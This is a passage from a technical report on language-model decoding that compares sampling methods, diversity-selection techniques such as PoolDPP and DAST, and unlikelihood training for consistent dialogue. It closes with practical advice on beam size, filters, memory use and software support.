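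*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls these improbable words the unreliable tail and proposes nucleus sampling to cut it off. Top-k sampling also cuts it off, but always keeps the same number of words. Keeping four is right in this example, but too many when only one word fits and too few when a hundred do. The nucleus, the set of words kept, shrinks as the model becomes more certain and usually contains between one and a thousand words.

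### Why independent draws can repeat an idea

In the earlier example, ten random draws usually include some version of text B, which a beam of 100 dropped. But text A and its variants have 88 percent of the probability, so on average about nine of the ten draws are versions of text A, and most of them differ only in wording. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, which proposes PoolDPP, points out that ordinary sampling does not discourage similar outputs, because the program draws each text independently.

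Raising the temperature to 1.5 would increase text B's share from 12 to 21 percent, but it would also make unsuitable words more likely. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, argue that randomness in the choice of tokens mostly changes the wording and not the line of reasoning. Their method trains a small network, while the model is generating, to predict the model's last layer from its first. The network predicts well when the texts repeat familiar ideas and badly when they do something new, so the program favours tokens that the network didn't expect. All the texts share one network, so an idea that appears in one text becomes less likely in the others. The method slows generation by less than 5 percent.

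The same answers can also recur across models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a task that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of its output, across temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the top 30 words in all three model families.

### Calibration as a limit on diversity

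Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, argue that the main obstacle to diversity is the model's probabilities and not the sampling method. They define two scores. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to acceptable outputs. Diversity measures how evenly it spreads its probability over them:

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

Here V is the set of acceptable outputs and H is the entropy of the model's choice among them. Diversity is 1 when all of them are equally likely. These are the scores for the example with four good words:

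| Method | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Plain sampling | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A program given the exact number of good words, four, could do better by keeping the top four and raising the temperature until they were equally likely. Both scores would then approach 1. This works only because every good word in the example is more probable than every unsuitable one, a property Banayeeanzade and colleagues call order calibration. They also define shape calibration, which requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of acceptable texts that begin with it.

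In a test of order calibration, a model was forced to continue with a chosen token and then completed the text greedily, and Qwen3.5-35B rated the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. The test covered 100 tokens at each of three consecutive positions, taking every tenth token from the top 1,000, and was repeated ten times. Good and bad tokens were mixed throughout the ranking. For a story beginning "In", the token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7 out of 10, while the token ranked 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to a story that scored 10. Any cutoff that keeps "Eco-Station" also keeps the token ranked 208th. The ratings are imperfect and matched human labels on about 81 percent of 100 texts.

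They then measured how much diversity such cutoffs lose. For the first two steps, an ideal filter allowed only tokens rated as good, and generation then continued normally. For each ordinary method, they tried many settings and chose the most diverse one with a validity of at least 0.8.

| Method | Diversity of meaning | Self-BLEU (0–1, lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter on two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
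| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p (keeps tokens above a fraction of the top one's probability) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Nucleus | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The ideal filter did best, but on both measures its lead over top-k is smaller than the spread of the scores (0.11 to 0.15 for diversity of meaning and 0.12 to 0.21 for self-BLEU). It also seems to have chosen among the good tokens with equal probability, so some of its gain may come from evening out the probabilities rather than from ranking the tokens better.

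To study the shape of the distribution alone, the researchers used tasks with a known set of correct answers, such as naming a random US state. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a rule that kept exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones scored 1.0 on both validity and diversity. The model ranked the valid tokens first, but ordinary filters didn't cut off the list in the right place. When the task was to write random numbers with a limit on their sum, even this rule fell short in all four model families tested, so the order of the tokens was wrong as well as the shape.

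Small losses of diversity multiply over a long text. Suppose two tokens are valid at each position, and each token in the ranking is r times as probable as the one above it. The invalid tokens then have a total probability of r². To keep that at or below 1 percent, r can't exceed 0.1, so the second valid token is at most a tenth as probable as the first. Diversity is then at most 0.68 at that position and about 0.02 over ten such positions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for temperature sampling, in which the limit on diversity approaches one half per position as validity approaches 1. A cutoff after the second token would avoid this limit, but only if the program could determine where to cut.

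Across nine model sizes, larger models were only slightly better at ordering tokens. The problem also appears in commercial models. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered Valparaíso, Chile.

The diversity score treats all acceptable outputs as equally desirable. That is right when the task is to name a random state, but some acceptable chatbot replies are better than others, so a chatbot's low score may partly reflect sensible preferences.

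### Picking a varied set from a pool

If single draws tend to repeat ideas, a program can draw many texts and keep a few that differ, as Ippolito and colleagues did with clusters. PoolDPP makes this choice with a determinant. It draws a pool of N texts, turns each one into an embedding of length 1, and gives each a quality score based on its probability P:

$$\kappa = P^{1/T}$$

T is a temperature for whole texts. For a pair of texts with similarity s, the determinant is

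$$\det = \kappa_1\,\kappa_2\,(1-s^2)$$

so it is quality times spread. To see why, picture each text as an arrow whose direction is its meaning and whose length is the square root of its quality. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram with the two arrows as sides. Similar texts point almost the same way and enclose almost no area, and two identical texts enclose none. For larger sets, the area becomes a volume.

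Suppose the three sentences about the bank keep their invented vectors and have probabilities of 0.30 for "the bank is shut", 0.20 for "they have closed already", and 0.05 for "the bank is open".

| Pair | Similarity | Determinant, T = 1 | Determinant, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shut" and "closed already" | 0.96 | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.078 = 0.0047 | 0.00028 |
| "shut" and "open" | 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.0096 | 0.00014 |
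| "closed already" and "open" | 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.0036 | 0.00004 |

With T = 1, the pair with different meanings ranks first, even though "open" is only a quarter as probable as "closed already". With T = 0.5, probability counts for more and the paraphrases rank first. The order switches at about T = 0.66.

PoolDPP has two versions. One looks for the set with the largest determinant, adding one text at a time. The other draws a set at random with probability proportional to its determinant, so at T = 1 it would return "shut" and "open" 54 percent of the time. To correct for probable texts turning up more often in the pool, the random version divides each text's quality by the probability of drawing it into the pool. The study proves that the error from using a limited pool shrinks in proportion to 1/N for the random version, but it has no such guarantee for the other.

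Determinantal beam search uses a similar determinant at every step of the search. PoolDPP uses its determinant only once, on finished texts, so its similarity measure can compare complete meanings and it doesn't discard any prefix early. But it has to generate far more text than it returns. In the open-ended test, it drew 400 continuations to return 10.

The study tested PoolDPP on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in three tasks:

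- **Open-ended text.** On 50 web texts, the largest-determinant version beat plain sampling on both quality and diversity. A simpler method, which sorts the pool into ten clusters and takes the most probable text from each, gave more probable texts with less variety. The random version did worse than clustering at medium levels of diversity.
- **Ambiguous database queries.** Asking for employees with managers in the New York office could mean that the managers work there or that the employees do. The program returned three database queries per question. The largest-determinant version covered 23.8 percent of the readings that people had listed, and 39.2 percent of its queries were correct. That was more accurate than clustering at any setting. Plain sampling at low temperatures was more accurate still, but covered fewer readings.
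- **Mathematics.** Ten plain samples contained a correct solution for 92.5 percent of the GSM8K school problems, compared with 91.5 percent for PoolDPP. PoolDPP's solutions were much more varied in meaning, but at its most varied setting only 50.2 percent of them were correct, compared with 68.2 percent for the plain samples.

In this report's terms, the mathematics results concern certainty and the overall share of correct solutions. The effective number of candidates rose from 2.3 to 3.5, so the solutions were less often right or wrong together, but a smaller share of them were correct, which cancelled the benefit. The embeddings separated correct from incorrect solutions only weakly, so making the solutions differ more in meaning didn't help to find more correct ones.

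Selecting from a pool also can't produce an answer that the pool doesn't contain. On the database task, the pools of 200 contained at most 42 percent of the listed readings, and PoolDPP recovered a little over half of those.

### Spacing the draws evenly

Ryoma Sato (not the Sato of the dialogue studies) presents DAST, a method meant to increase diversity without a trade-off. It builds on arithmetic sampling, which Vilnis and colleagues introduced in 2023. The vocabulary can be pictured as a circle, with each word's arc proportional to its probability. An ordinary draw spins one pointer. To draw three texts, arithmetic sampling spins three pointers fixed 120 degrees apart.

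In the example with four good words, the first word takes up half of the circle. Three independent draws would all land on it 12.5 percent of the time and all miss it 12.5 percent of the time, while three evenly spaced pointers always land on it once or twice. The second word takes up a quarter of the circle. The chance of landing on it at least once rises from 58 percent with independent draws to 75 percent with evenly spaced pointers, though each pointer still lands on it 25 percent of the time.

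The evenly spaced pointers in arithmetic sampling can still land on two words with the same meaning. For a question about which day most people call home, the method gave answers starting with "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween". DAST reorders the vocabulary so that similar words sit next to each other, and the answers then began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother". Computing the new order takes at most a few minutes per model, and sampling then takes about two microseconds longer per token.

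Sato tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on ProtoQA, a set of questions with many possible answers. Each method gave three answers and was scored on the share of popular human answers they covered. Both arithmetic sampling and DAST scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than independent draws. Nearly all of this gain came from arithmetic sampling, the 2023 method. DAST's new word order added at most 0.33 points, and this addition was clearly larger than the margin of error for only two of the four models.

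The claim of no trade-off is correct for each output taken alone, because its probabilities don't change. The share of acceptable replies therefore stays the same on average. If six in ten draws are acceptable, ten evenly spaced draws still contain six on average. But Certainty times Variety equals that share, so Variety must fall whenever Certainty rises. As with wider beams, that fall does no harm by itself.

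The method also can't make an unlikely answer common. Sato proves that a text with probability P is certain to appear among 1/P evenly spaced draws, rounded up, which independent draws can't guarantee. For a text of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, the guarantee requires about 27,000 draws. The spacing helps most at the first word where the texts differ, because after that the pointers are in different parts of the tree. Short answers like those in ProtoQA are therefore a favourable test of the method.

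### Unlikelihood training

Sampling leaves the model's probabilities as they are. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued that these probabilities were the problem. With greedy decoding, 43 percent of the word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They changed the training to also lower the probability of unwanted tokens. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to replies that contradict the conversation.

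Each training example needs a good reply and a bad one. Let $y^+_t$ be the tokens of the good reply and $y^-_t$ those of the bad one. The quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \ln p(y^+_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \ln\big(1-p(y^-_t)\big)$$

where each probability depends on the conversation and on the earlier tokens of the same reply. The left-hand sum is ordinary training, which raises the probability of the good reply. The right-hand sum is large when the model gives bad tokens a high probability. A bad token with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.92 to it, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The weight α sets how much this part counts.

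Suppose the model has to answer a question where "No" is correct, but it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and all other words 0.1. The table shows how strongly one training step pushes the score of each word up or down, before the learning rate scales it:

| Reply begins with | Probability | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (bad) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −6.6 |
| "No" (good) | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1.15 | +5.2 |
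| Anything else | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | +1.4 |

A larger α lowers the probability of "Yes" more, but it also raises the probability of words that the training examples give no reason to prefer. This may be one reason strong penalties can damage a model's general ability. When Li and colleagues used a related penalty against overused words, the model's perplexity on ordinary conversation, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 11.4 at α = 1 to 14.4 at α = 1,000.

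To make training examples, Sato and colleagues took 2,000 items from the corpus they had used for their test, and turned each into four questions. For a chatbot that has said it lives in Leeds, the four would be:

| Question | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Do you live in Leeds? | Yes, I live in Leeds. | No, I live in York. |
| Do you live in York? | No, I live in Leeds. | Yes, I live in York. |
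| Don't you live in Leeds? | Yes, I live in Leeds. | No, I live in York. |
| Don't you live in York? | No, I live in Leeds. | Yes, I live in York. |

This gave 8,000 examples, split at random into 7,200 for training and 800 for choosing the settings. Half the good replies begin with "Yes" and half with "No", and both answers occur with both phrasings. A model therefore can't do well by always giving the same answer or by reacting to the word "don't".

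### Why retraining can raise both scores

Certainty and Variety can rise together only if the overall share of acceptable replies rises. With ordinary beam search, 57 percent of Blender 3B's replies to refutation questions were acceptable. At that share, a Certainty of 0.94 would limit Variety to about 0.60. The model trained with α = 10 had a Certainty of 0.94 and a Variety of 0.97 because about 91 percent of its replies were acceptable.

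Sampling and diverse beam search mostly change how acceptable replies are spread among the lists, not the overall share of replies that are acceptable. A search can raise that share a little by favouring more probable texts, but only if the model assigns higher probabilities to acceptable replies than to contradictory ones. Unlikelihood training changes those probabilities.

The penalty is necessary because a contradiction often shares most of its words with a consistent reply, and training on good replies alone raises the probability of those words in both. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who has worked in real estate for 12 years. Their ordinary model gave a slightly higher probability per token to a reply that said "fifteen years" than to one that correctly said 12. Sato and colleagues' control model (α = 0) was trained on the same good replies without the penalty, and its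 average share was 0.58, lower than the original model's 0.64 with beam search.

### Does the gain carry over to other dialogue?

The training questions had the same form as the test questions, and Sato and colleagues didn't test the trained model on ordinary conversation.

Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They trained a model on whole conversations about people's lives and hobbies, each followed by a reply marked as acceptable or contradictory. They then gave it test conversations with two possible replies, one of which contradicted an earlier statement. They recorded how often the model rated the other reply as more probable:

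| The other reply | Ordinary training | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from what the speaker said | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Neutral | 36.8% | 69.8% |

Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.8, so the training did little harm to the model's general performance. The method also works on whole conversations that don't end in a yes/no question. However, the training and test examples again had the same form and came from the same collection, and the model only rated replies that already existed. In the thesis test of ten dialogue models, such ratings poorly predicted how often a model's own replies were contradictory. Li and colleagues asked people to judge their models for repetition and dull wording, but not for contradictions.

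The 2024 collection by Sato and colleagues gives a reason to expect a smaller gain elsewhere, because the contradictions that models produce differ from those that people or templates produce. Among replies that at least one of three judges called contradictory, all three agreed on 78.4 percent of those written by people but only 30.4 percent of those written by models, because many of the models' replies were ambiguous. One model said an interview had gone well because the company had called back to set up an interview, which is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview. A bad reply such as "No, I live in York" teaches a model little about avoiding this. Contradiction detectors trained on human-written examples also did much worse on models' replies, and unlikelihood training may have the same weakness.

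Other researchers have used the method successfully on different problems. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) uses it to stop translation systems from translating into the wrong language. Its review of earlier work describes a dialogue model by Song and colleagues that benefited from marked examples taken from outside dialogue. This is some evidence that the gain can carry over, but not for the Blender model or its yes/no training. A direct test would give that model the open questions from the 2024 collection and have people judge ten replies to each.

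### Rewarding variety during training

Newer methods need no templates because they train on the model's own outputs. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates texts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Rewarding only quality tends to narrow a model's range of outputs, so two studies from 2025 also reward variety.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a separate program to recognize when two texts differ in meaning and not just in wording, and combines its output with a quality reward. Models trained on the combined reward solved problems more often than models trained for quality alone, both in a single attempt (the overall share) and in at least one of several attempts (Certainty). Unlikelihood training also raised both measures.

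Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use the determinant as the reward. They sample a group of replies to each prompt and reward the group for the volume its embeddings span, so the model learns to produce the kind of varied set that PoolDPP has to pick out afterwards. They report much more variety in meaning without a loss of quality on instruction-following, summaries, stories and reasoning. They measured variety on ten replies sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the result doesn't show whether beam search candidates would also become more varied.

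## Choosing a beam size for a given use

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so they have to work with its existing probabilities. The beam size they need depends mainly on how the candidate list will be used. Published results rarely match a new task closely enough to determine the right size, so it is worth running a small pilot first.

### A pilot procedure

1. Decide what the list is for, and write down what counts as acceptable before looking at any output. Collect a few hundred inputs from the real use and set a third of them aside.
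2. Run beam sizes of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 on the rest. Save every finished text with its log-probability, and keep all other settings the same.
3. Score the runs with n fixed, for example on the first five texts from each beam of 5 or more, and then again with n = B, to separate the effect of the search from that of a longer list.
4. Label a sample of the texts by hand, without knowing which beam size produced them.
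5. Compute Certainty, the overall share of acceptable texts and the effective number of candidates, next to the chance baseline for each list length. Also score the final output, meaning the text that the user would actually get.
6. Sample from the same model for the same amount of computing time, and score those lists in the same way.
7. Choose the smallest beam size after which the final output stops improving, and check it on the inputs set aside.

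A person can estimate Certainty and Variety without labelling every text. To measure Certainty, they read down each list only as far as the first acceptable text. Variety is the overall share of acceptable texts divided by Certainty, and to estimate that share they need to label only one text picked at random from each list. With 300 lists and a share near 0.6, this estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. Labelling every text would reduce it to about 2.0 points if the lists vary as much as estimated with the beta model for DialoGPT 345M.

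Step 7 needs a paired comparison, because both beam sizes run on the same inputs. Suppose that going from B = 10 to B = 20 fixes the final output for 20 of 300 inputs and spoils it for 10. The gain is 3.3 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{20+10-10^2/300}}{300} = 0.018$$

or 1.8 points, so the gain could still be luck.

Default settings can distort the results of a pilot. vLLM, a program for running language models, ranks candidates by log-probability divided by the number of tokens raised to a power, which is 1 by default. A power of 0 gives the plain log-probability that Sato and colleagues used. In the earlier example, an empty translation had a log-probability of −6.9 and a good one of 21 tokens, counting the end token, had −10.2. Any power above about 0.13, including the default, ranks the good one first.

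### When a filter makes a wider beam worthwhile

The following calculation uses the published scores of DialoGPT 345M on refutation questions but is not part of the study. Suppose a filter passes 95 percent of good replies and a fraction b of bad ones, and the chatbot sends one of the survivors at random. The chance that this reply is acceptable is

$$\text{Certainty} \times \frac{0.95\,V}{0.95\,V + b\,(1-V)}$$

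where V is Variety. At B = 10, Certainty is 0.917 and Variety is 0.669. With b = 0.1, ten replies from a list that holds a good one contain on average 6.69 good and 3.31 bad replies. The filter passes 6.36 of the good and 0.33 of the bad, so 95 percent of the survivors are good. Multiplying by 0.917 gives 87 percent. At B = 40, Certainty is 1.0 and Variety is 0.58, and the result is 93 percent.

| Fraction of bad replies that pass (b) | Acceptable at B = 10 | Acceptable at B = 40 |
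|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 84% |
| 0.47 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 65% |
| No filter | 61% | 58% |

At b = 0.1, the narrow beam fails mostly because 8.3 percent of its lists contain no good replies, while the wide beam fails only because bad replies get past the filter. The two beam sizes perform equally well near b = 0.47.

The best contradiction detectors in the 2024 study, with accuracies of 69 to 80 percent on an even mix of good and bad replies, are close to that point. If they kept that accuracy while passing 95 percent of good replies, they would pass 35 to 57 percent of bad ones. B = 40 would then gain 1.4 points with the most accurate detector and lose 1.0 with the least accurate, so improving the filter should come before widening the beam.

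The calculation assumes that every list with a good reply has the average share of good replies. Real lists vary, and a list with one good reply in ten loses far more from filter errors than a list with nine good replies gains. Under the beta model, the figure for B = 10 and b = 0.1 drops from 87 to about 83 percent. The figure for B = 40 would also drop, but how much depends on how unevenly the good replies are spread, which the study doesn't report.

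The calculation also ignores cases where the filter rejects every reply. The program can then run a wider beam for that question alone. When all ten replies are bad and b = 0.1, the filter rejects all of them 35 percent of the time if its errors are independent, and 90 percent of the time if it always accepts or rejects the whole list together. This would happen for roughly 3 to 7 percent of questions, so rerunning them at B = 40 would add at most 30 percent to the computation, compared with 300 percent for using B = 40 everywhere.

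### What each use needs

A system that sends only the top text needs a beam wide enough to find probable text but not so wide that it reaches the model's errors. For translation, a beam of about 5 is a sensible start, and 7 and 10 are also worth trying in a pilot, since results for many languages in the 2026 multilingual study were still improving at 7. In dialogue, people rated greedy decoding slightly higher than beam search, so a chatbot has little reason to use beam search for a single reply.

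**A filter.** Here the list needs at least one acceptable text, and near-copies don't help. The filter formula can also compare ways of producing ten replies, using the scores that Sato and colleagues published for Blender 3B. These are the percentages of final replies that are acceptable, averaged over confirmation and refutation questions:

| Ten replies from | b = 0.1 | b = 0.35 | b = 0.57 | No filter |
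|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 79% | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| Nucleus sampling | 93% | 79% | 71% | 61% |

Sampling does better than beam search with all three filters and worse only without a filter. With the good filter it leads by 14 points, a larger gain than DialoGPT got from widening its beam from 10 to 40, and it needs no more model runs than a beam of 10. The comparison is rough because the study dropped different questions for each method, but it suggests trying ten samples before a wider beam.

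When a reranker chooses the final text, the useful size of the pool depends on how well it separates good texts from bad ones. The formula for the largest useful pool shows how quickly the benefit runs out when the reranker is weak. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (Farooq and Kanojia, 2026) tests this with a translator that runs on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The translator uses greedy decoding, then compares embeddings of the source and the translation. If their similarity is below a threshold, it generates 3, 5 or 10 candidates with beam search and picks one.

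One experiment compared three ways of choosing a translation, using 1,012 English sentences translated into Spanish. With ten candidates, choosing the one with the best embedding similarity lowered BLEU by 0.14 points compared with greedy decoding, so it gave no significant gain. Choosing the one most similar to the other candidates, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, raised BLEU by 0.67 points. Forcing the search to reuse words from the first translation lowered it by 0.96 points, probably because the system had just flagged that translation as weak.

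The same embedding score was therefore useful for deciding when to try again but not for choosing among similar candidates. This supports running a wider search only when a check fails. Farooq and Kanojia didn't test the top text from each beam, though, so some of the 0.67 points may come from beam search rather than from choosing by similarity.

The best pool size depended on the measure. BLEU rose most with ten candidates (0.67 points, against 0.59 with three and 0.47 with five). COMET, a score from a neural network trained on human ratings, rose most with three (0.0020, against 0.0011 with ten). Farooq and Kanojia conclude that larger pools improve the wording but harm the meaning. The differences between sizes are small, and they compared each size only with greedy decoding, so the results are weak evidence for any particular size.

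Someone choosing between answers needs texts that differ in meaning, which a wider beam rarely adds. The better-supported method is to sample a large pool and pick a varied set from it, as PoolDPP does. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports that a small embedding model worked as well as a larger one on open-ended text, but in mathematics the larger one picked up differences between solutions that the small one missed. It also reports that the version of PoolDPP that picks the set with the largest determinant needs a high temperature for whole texts, or it returns near-copies of the most probable one. Beam search still suits someone who wants several phrasings of one translation.

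**Uncertainty estimates.** Fadeeva and colleagues' results favour a beam over samples for answers of a few tokens, but not for longer ones.

### Memory and time

As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store is called the key-value cache. If a program copies the input for every beam, the cache grows in proportion to B. Pun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize the Cob, Then the Kernel*, keep one copy of the input, so the number of tokens in the cache is

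$$P + B\,(N-1)$$

where P is the length of the input and N the length of the output. The last token needs no place because nothing comes after it. For an input of 1,000 tokens and an output of 200, greedy decoding stores 1,199 tokens. A beam of 10 stores 2,990 with a shared input and 11,990 without. Sharing saves most when the input is long and the output short.

Pun and colleagues work on recommendation systems, where a model writes each recommended item as a code of three tokens. Beams there can exceed a thousand, and the whole answer often has to arrive within 10 to 100 milliseconds. They compared their program with vLLM on one of Huawei's Ascend processors, using inputs of 1,024 tokens:

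| Model and beam size | vLLM, milliseconds | Beam-aware program, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, B = 128 | 245 | 59 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, B = 512 | 1,989 | 79 |
| 8 billion parameters, B = 128 | 385 | 175 |
| 8 billion parameters, B = 512 | 2,144 | 246 |

Going from 128 to 512 beams added about 1.75 seconds in vLLM for both models, although one has almost five times as many parameters as the other. Nearly all of the increase must be overhead, since time spent running the model would have grown much more for the larger one. vLLM runs beam search as a loop outside its main engine. After every token, it sends the candidates' scores to the ordinary processor, chooses the survivors there and submits them as new requests. For the smaller model at B = 512, the accelerator was working for only about 180 of the 1,952 milliseconds after the first token. The beam-aware program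 keeps the whole search on the accelerator, and its time per token rose only 1.7 to 1.9 times when the beam size quadrupled.

The comparison used three-token outputs and beams in the hundreds, which are far from typical for a chatbot or translator, so the gap won't be the same size there. It still shows why step 6 of the pilot should match computing time instead of the number of model runs, since ten samples don't need the extra traffic that beam search needs after every token.

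*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that sharing the cache between beams let a live advertising system answer 25 percent more queries per second than ordinary caching did. It also reports that beam size mattered more at later tokens than at earlier ones, so the system varies the beam size from step to step. That pattern may not hold for ordinary text, where beam search often loses good candidates in the first few words.

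On small devices, loading models can take longer than searching. Farooq and Kanojia's second pass added 23.9 seconds per utterance when the computer had to reload each model, and 13.2 seconds when all the models stayed in memory.

### Which software still offers beam search

Ordinary beam search is still widely available in 2026, but it often doesn't work with the features that make generation fast:

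| Software | Beam search | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | Yes | Diverse beam search is now a separate add-on |
| vLLM | Yes | Returns as many texts as the beam size |
| TensorRT-LLM | Yes | Two speed features have to be off |
| SGLang | Since version 0.5.19 | Not with speculative decoding, or when separate machines read the input and write the output |
| xLLM | Yes | |

Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for version 5.11 of its Transformers library, lists beam search with and without random sampling, but not diverse beam search, which the library calls group beam search. According to a forum thread, *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*, the maintainers moved it from the library to a separate download. Hugging Face's *group beam search* describes this add-on, which matches the version in the library before 4.56.0. The user sets the beam size, the number of groups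 and the penalty. At the default penalty of 0, every group runs the same search and returns the same texts. The example on the page uses six beams, three groups and a penalty of 1.0, above the range of 0.2 to 0.8 that worked for most tasks in the original study.

In a pilot with n fixed, vLLM users have to shorten the list of returned texts themselves, because vLLM always returns as many texts as the beam size. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for running models on its chips, can return fewer. But according to NVIDIA's *Sampling* guide, users must set the beam size when they load the model, so testing six beam sizes means loading it six times.

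SGLang recently added beam search, according to Daily News' *SGLang v0.5.19 Released with New Model Support and Performance Optimizations*. The feature doesn't yet work with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. For sampling, SGLang's *sampling params* guide recommends sending the same prompt several times instead of requesting several outputs at once. xLLM's *Offline Inference* guide includes a beam search example with a beam size of 2.

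Commercial interfaces give users less choice. vLLM's developers note that OpenAI's text completion interface doesn't support beam search, and Wang and colleagues say standard interfaces commonly offer greedy decoding. A user could in principle rebuild beam search from one-token requests, if the interface accepts a partly written reply and returns the most probable next tokens. OpenAI returns at most 20 of these, so the search would be exact only up to B = 20. Generating 50 tokens with a beam of 10 would take nearly 500 requests. For most users of commercial chatbots, the practical choice is how many samples to draw.

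### Warning signs in a pilot

| What the pilot finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty rises with n = B but not with n fixed | The list got longer and the search didn't improve | Keep the narrow beam and compare it with sampling |
| The top text becomes more probable but worse | Model error | Narrow the beam |
| The top text gets shorter as the beam widens | Length bias | Normalise for length, then test all the beam sizes again |
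| The top text becomes less probable as the beam widens | Search error, or a length penalty that changes the ranking | Compare plain log-probabilities |
| Variety falls but the overall share doesn't | More lists now hold an acceptable text | Nothing, as this does no harm |
| The overall share falls | The added candidates are worse | Measure what fraction of bad texts the filter passes |
| Certainty is much lower for beam search than for sampling | Near-copies that succeed or fail together | Sample, or use diverse beam search |
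| Certainty is low for both | The model is bad at some of the inputs | Change or retrain the model |
| Certainty rises but the final output doesn't improve | The filter or reranker picks badly | Improve it before widening the beam |
| Many lists succeed because of one text | Possible labelling errors | Check those texts by hand |
| Fewer inputs get a score as the lists grow | The labelling rule drops lists with unclear texts | Count unclear texts as unacceptable and keep every input |
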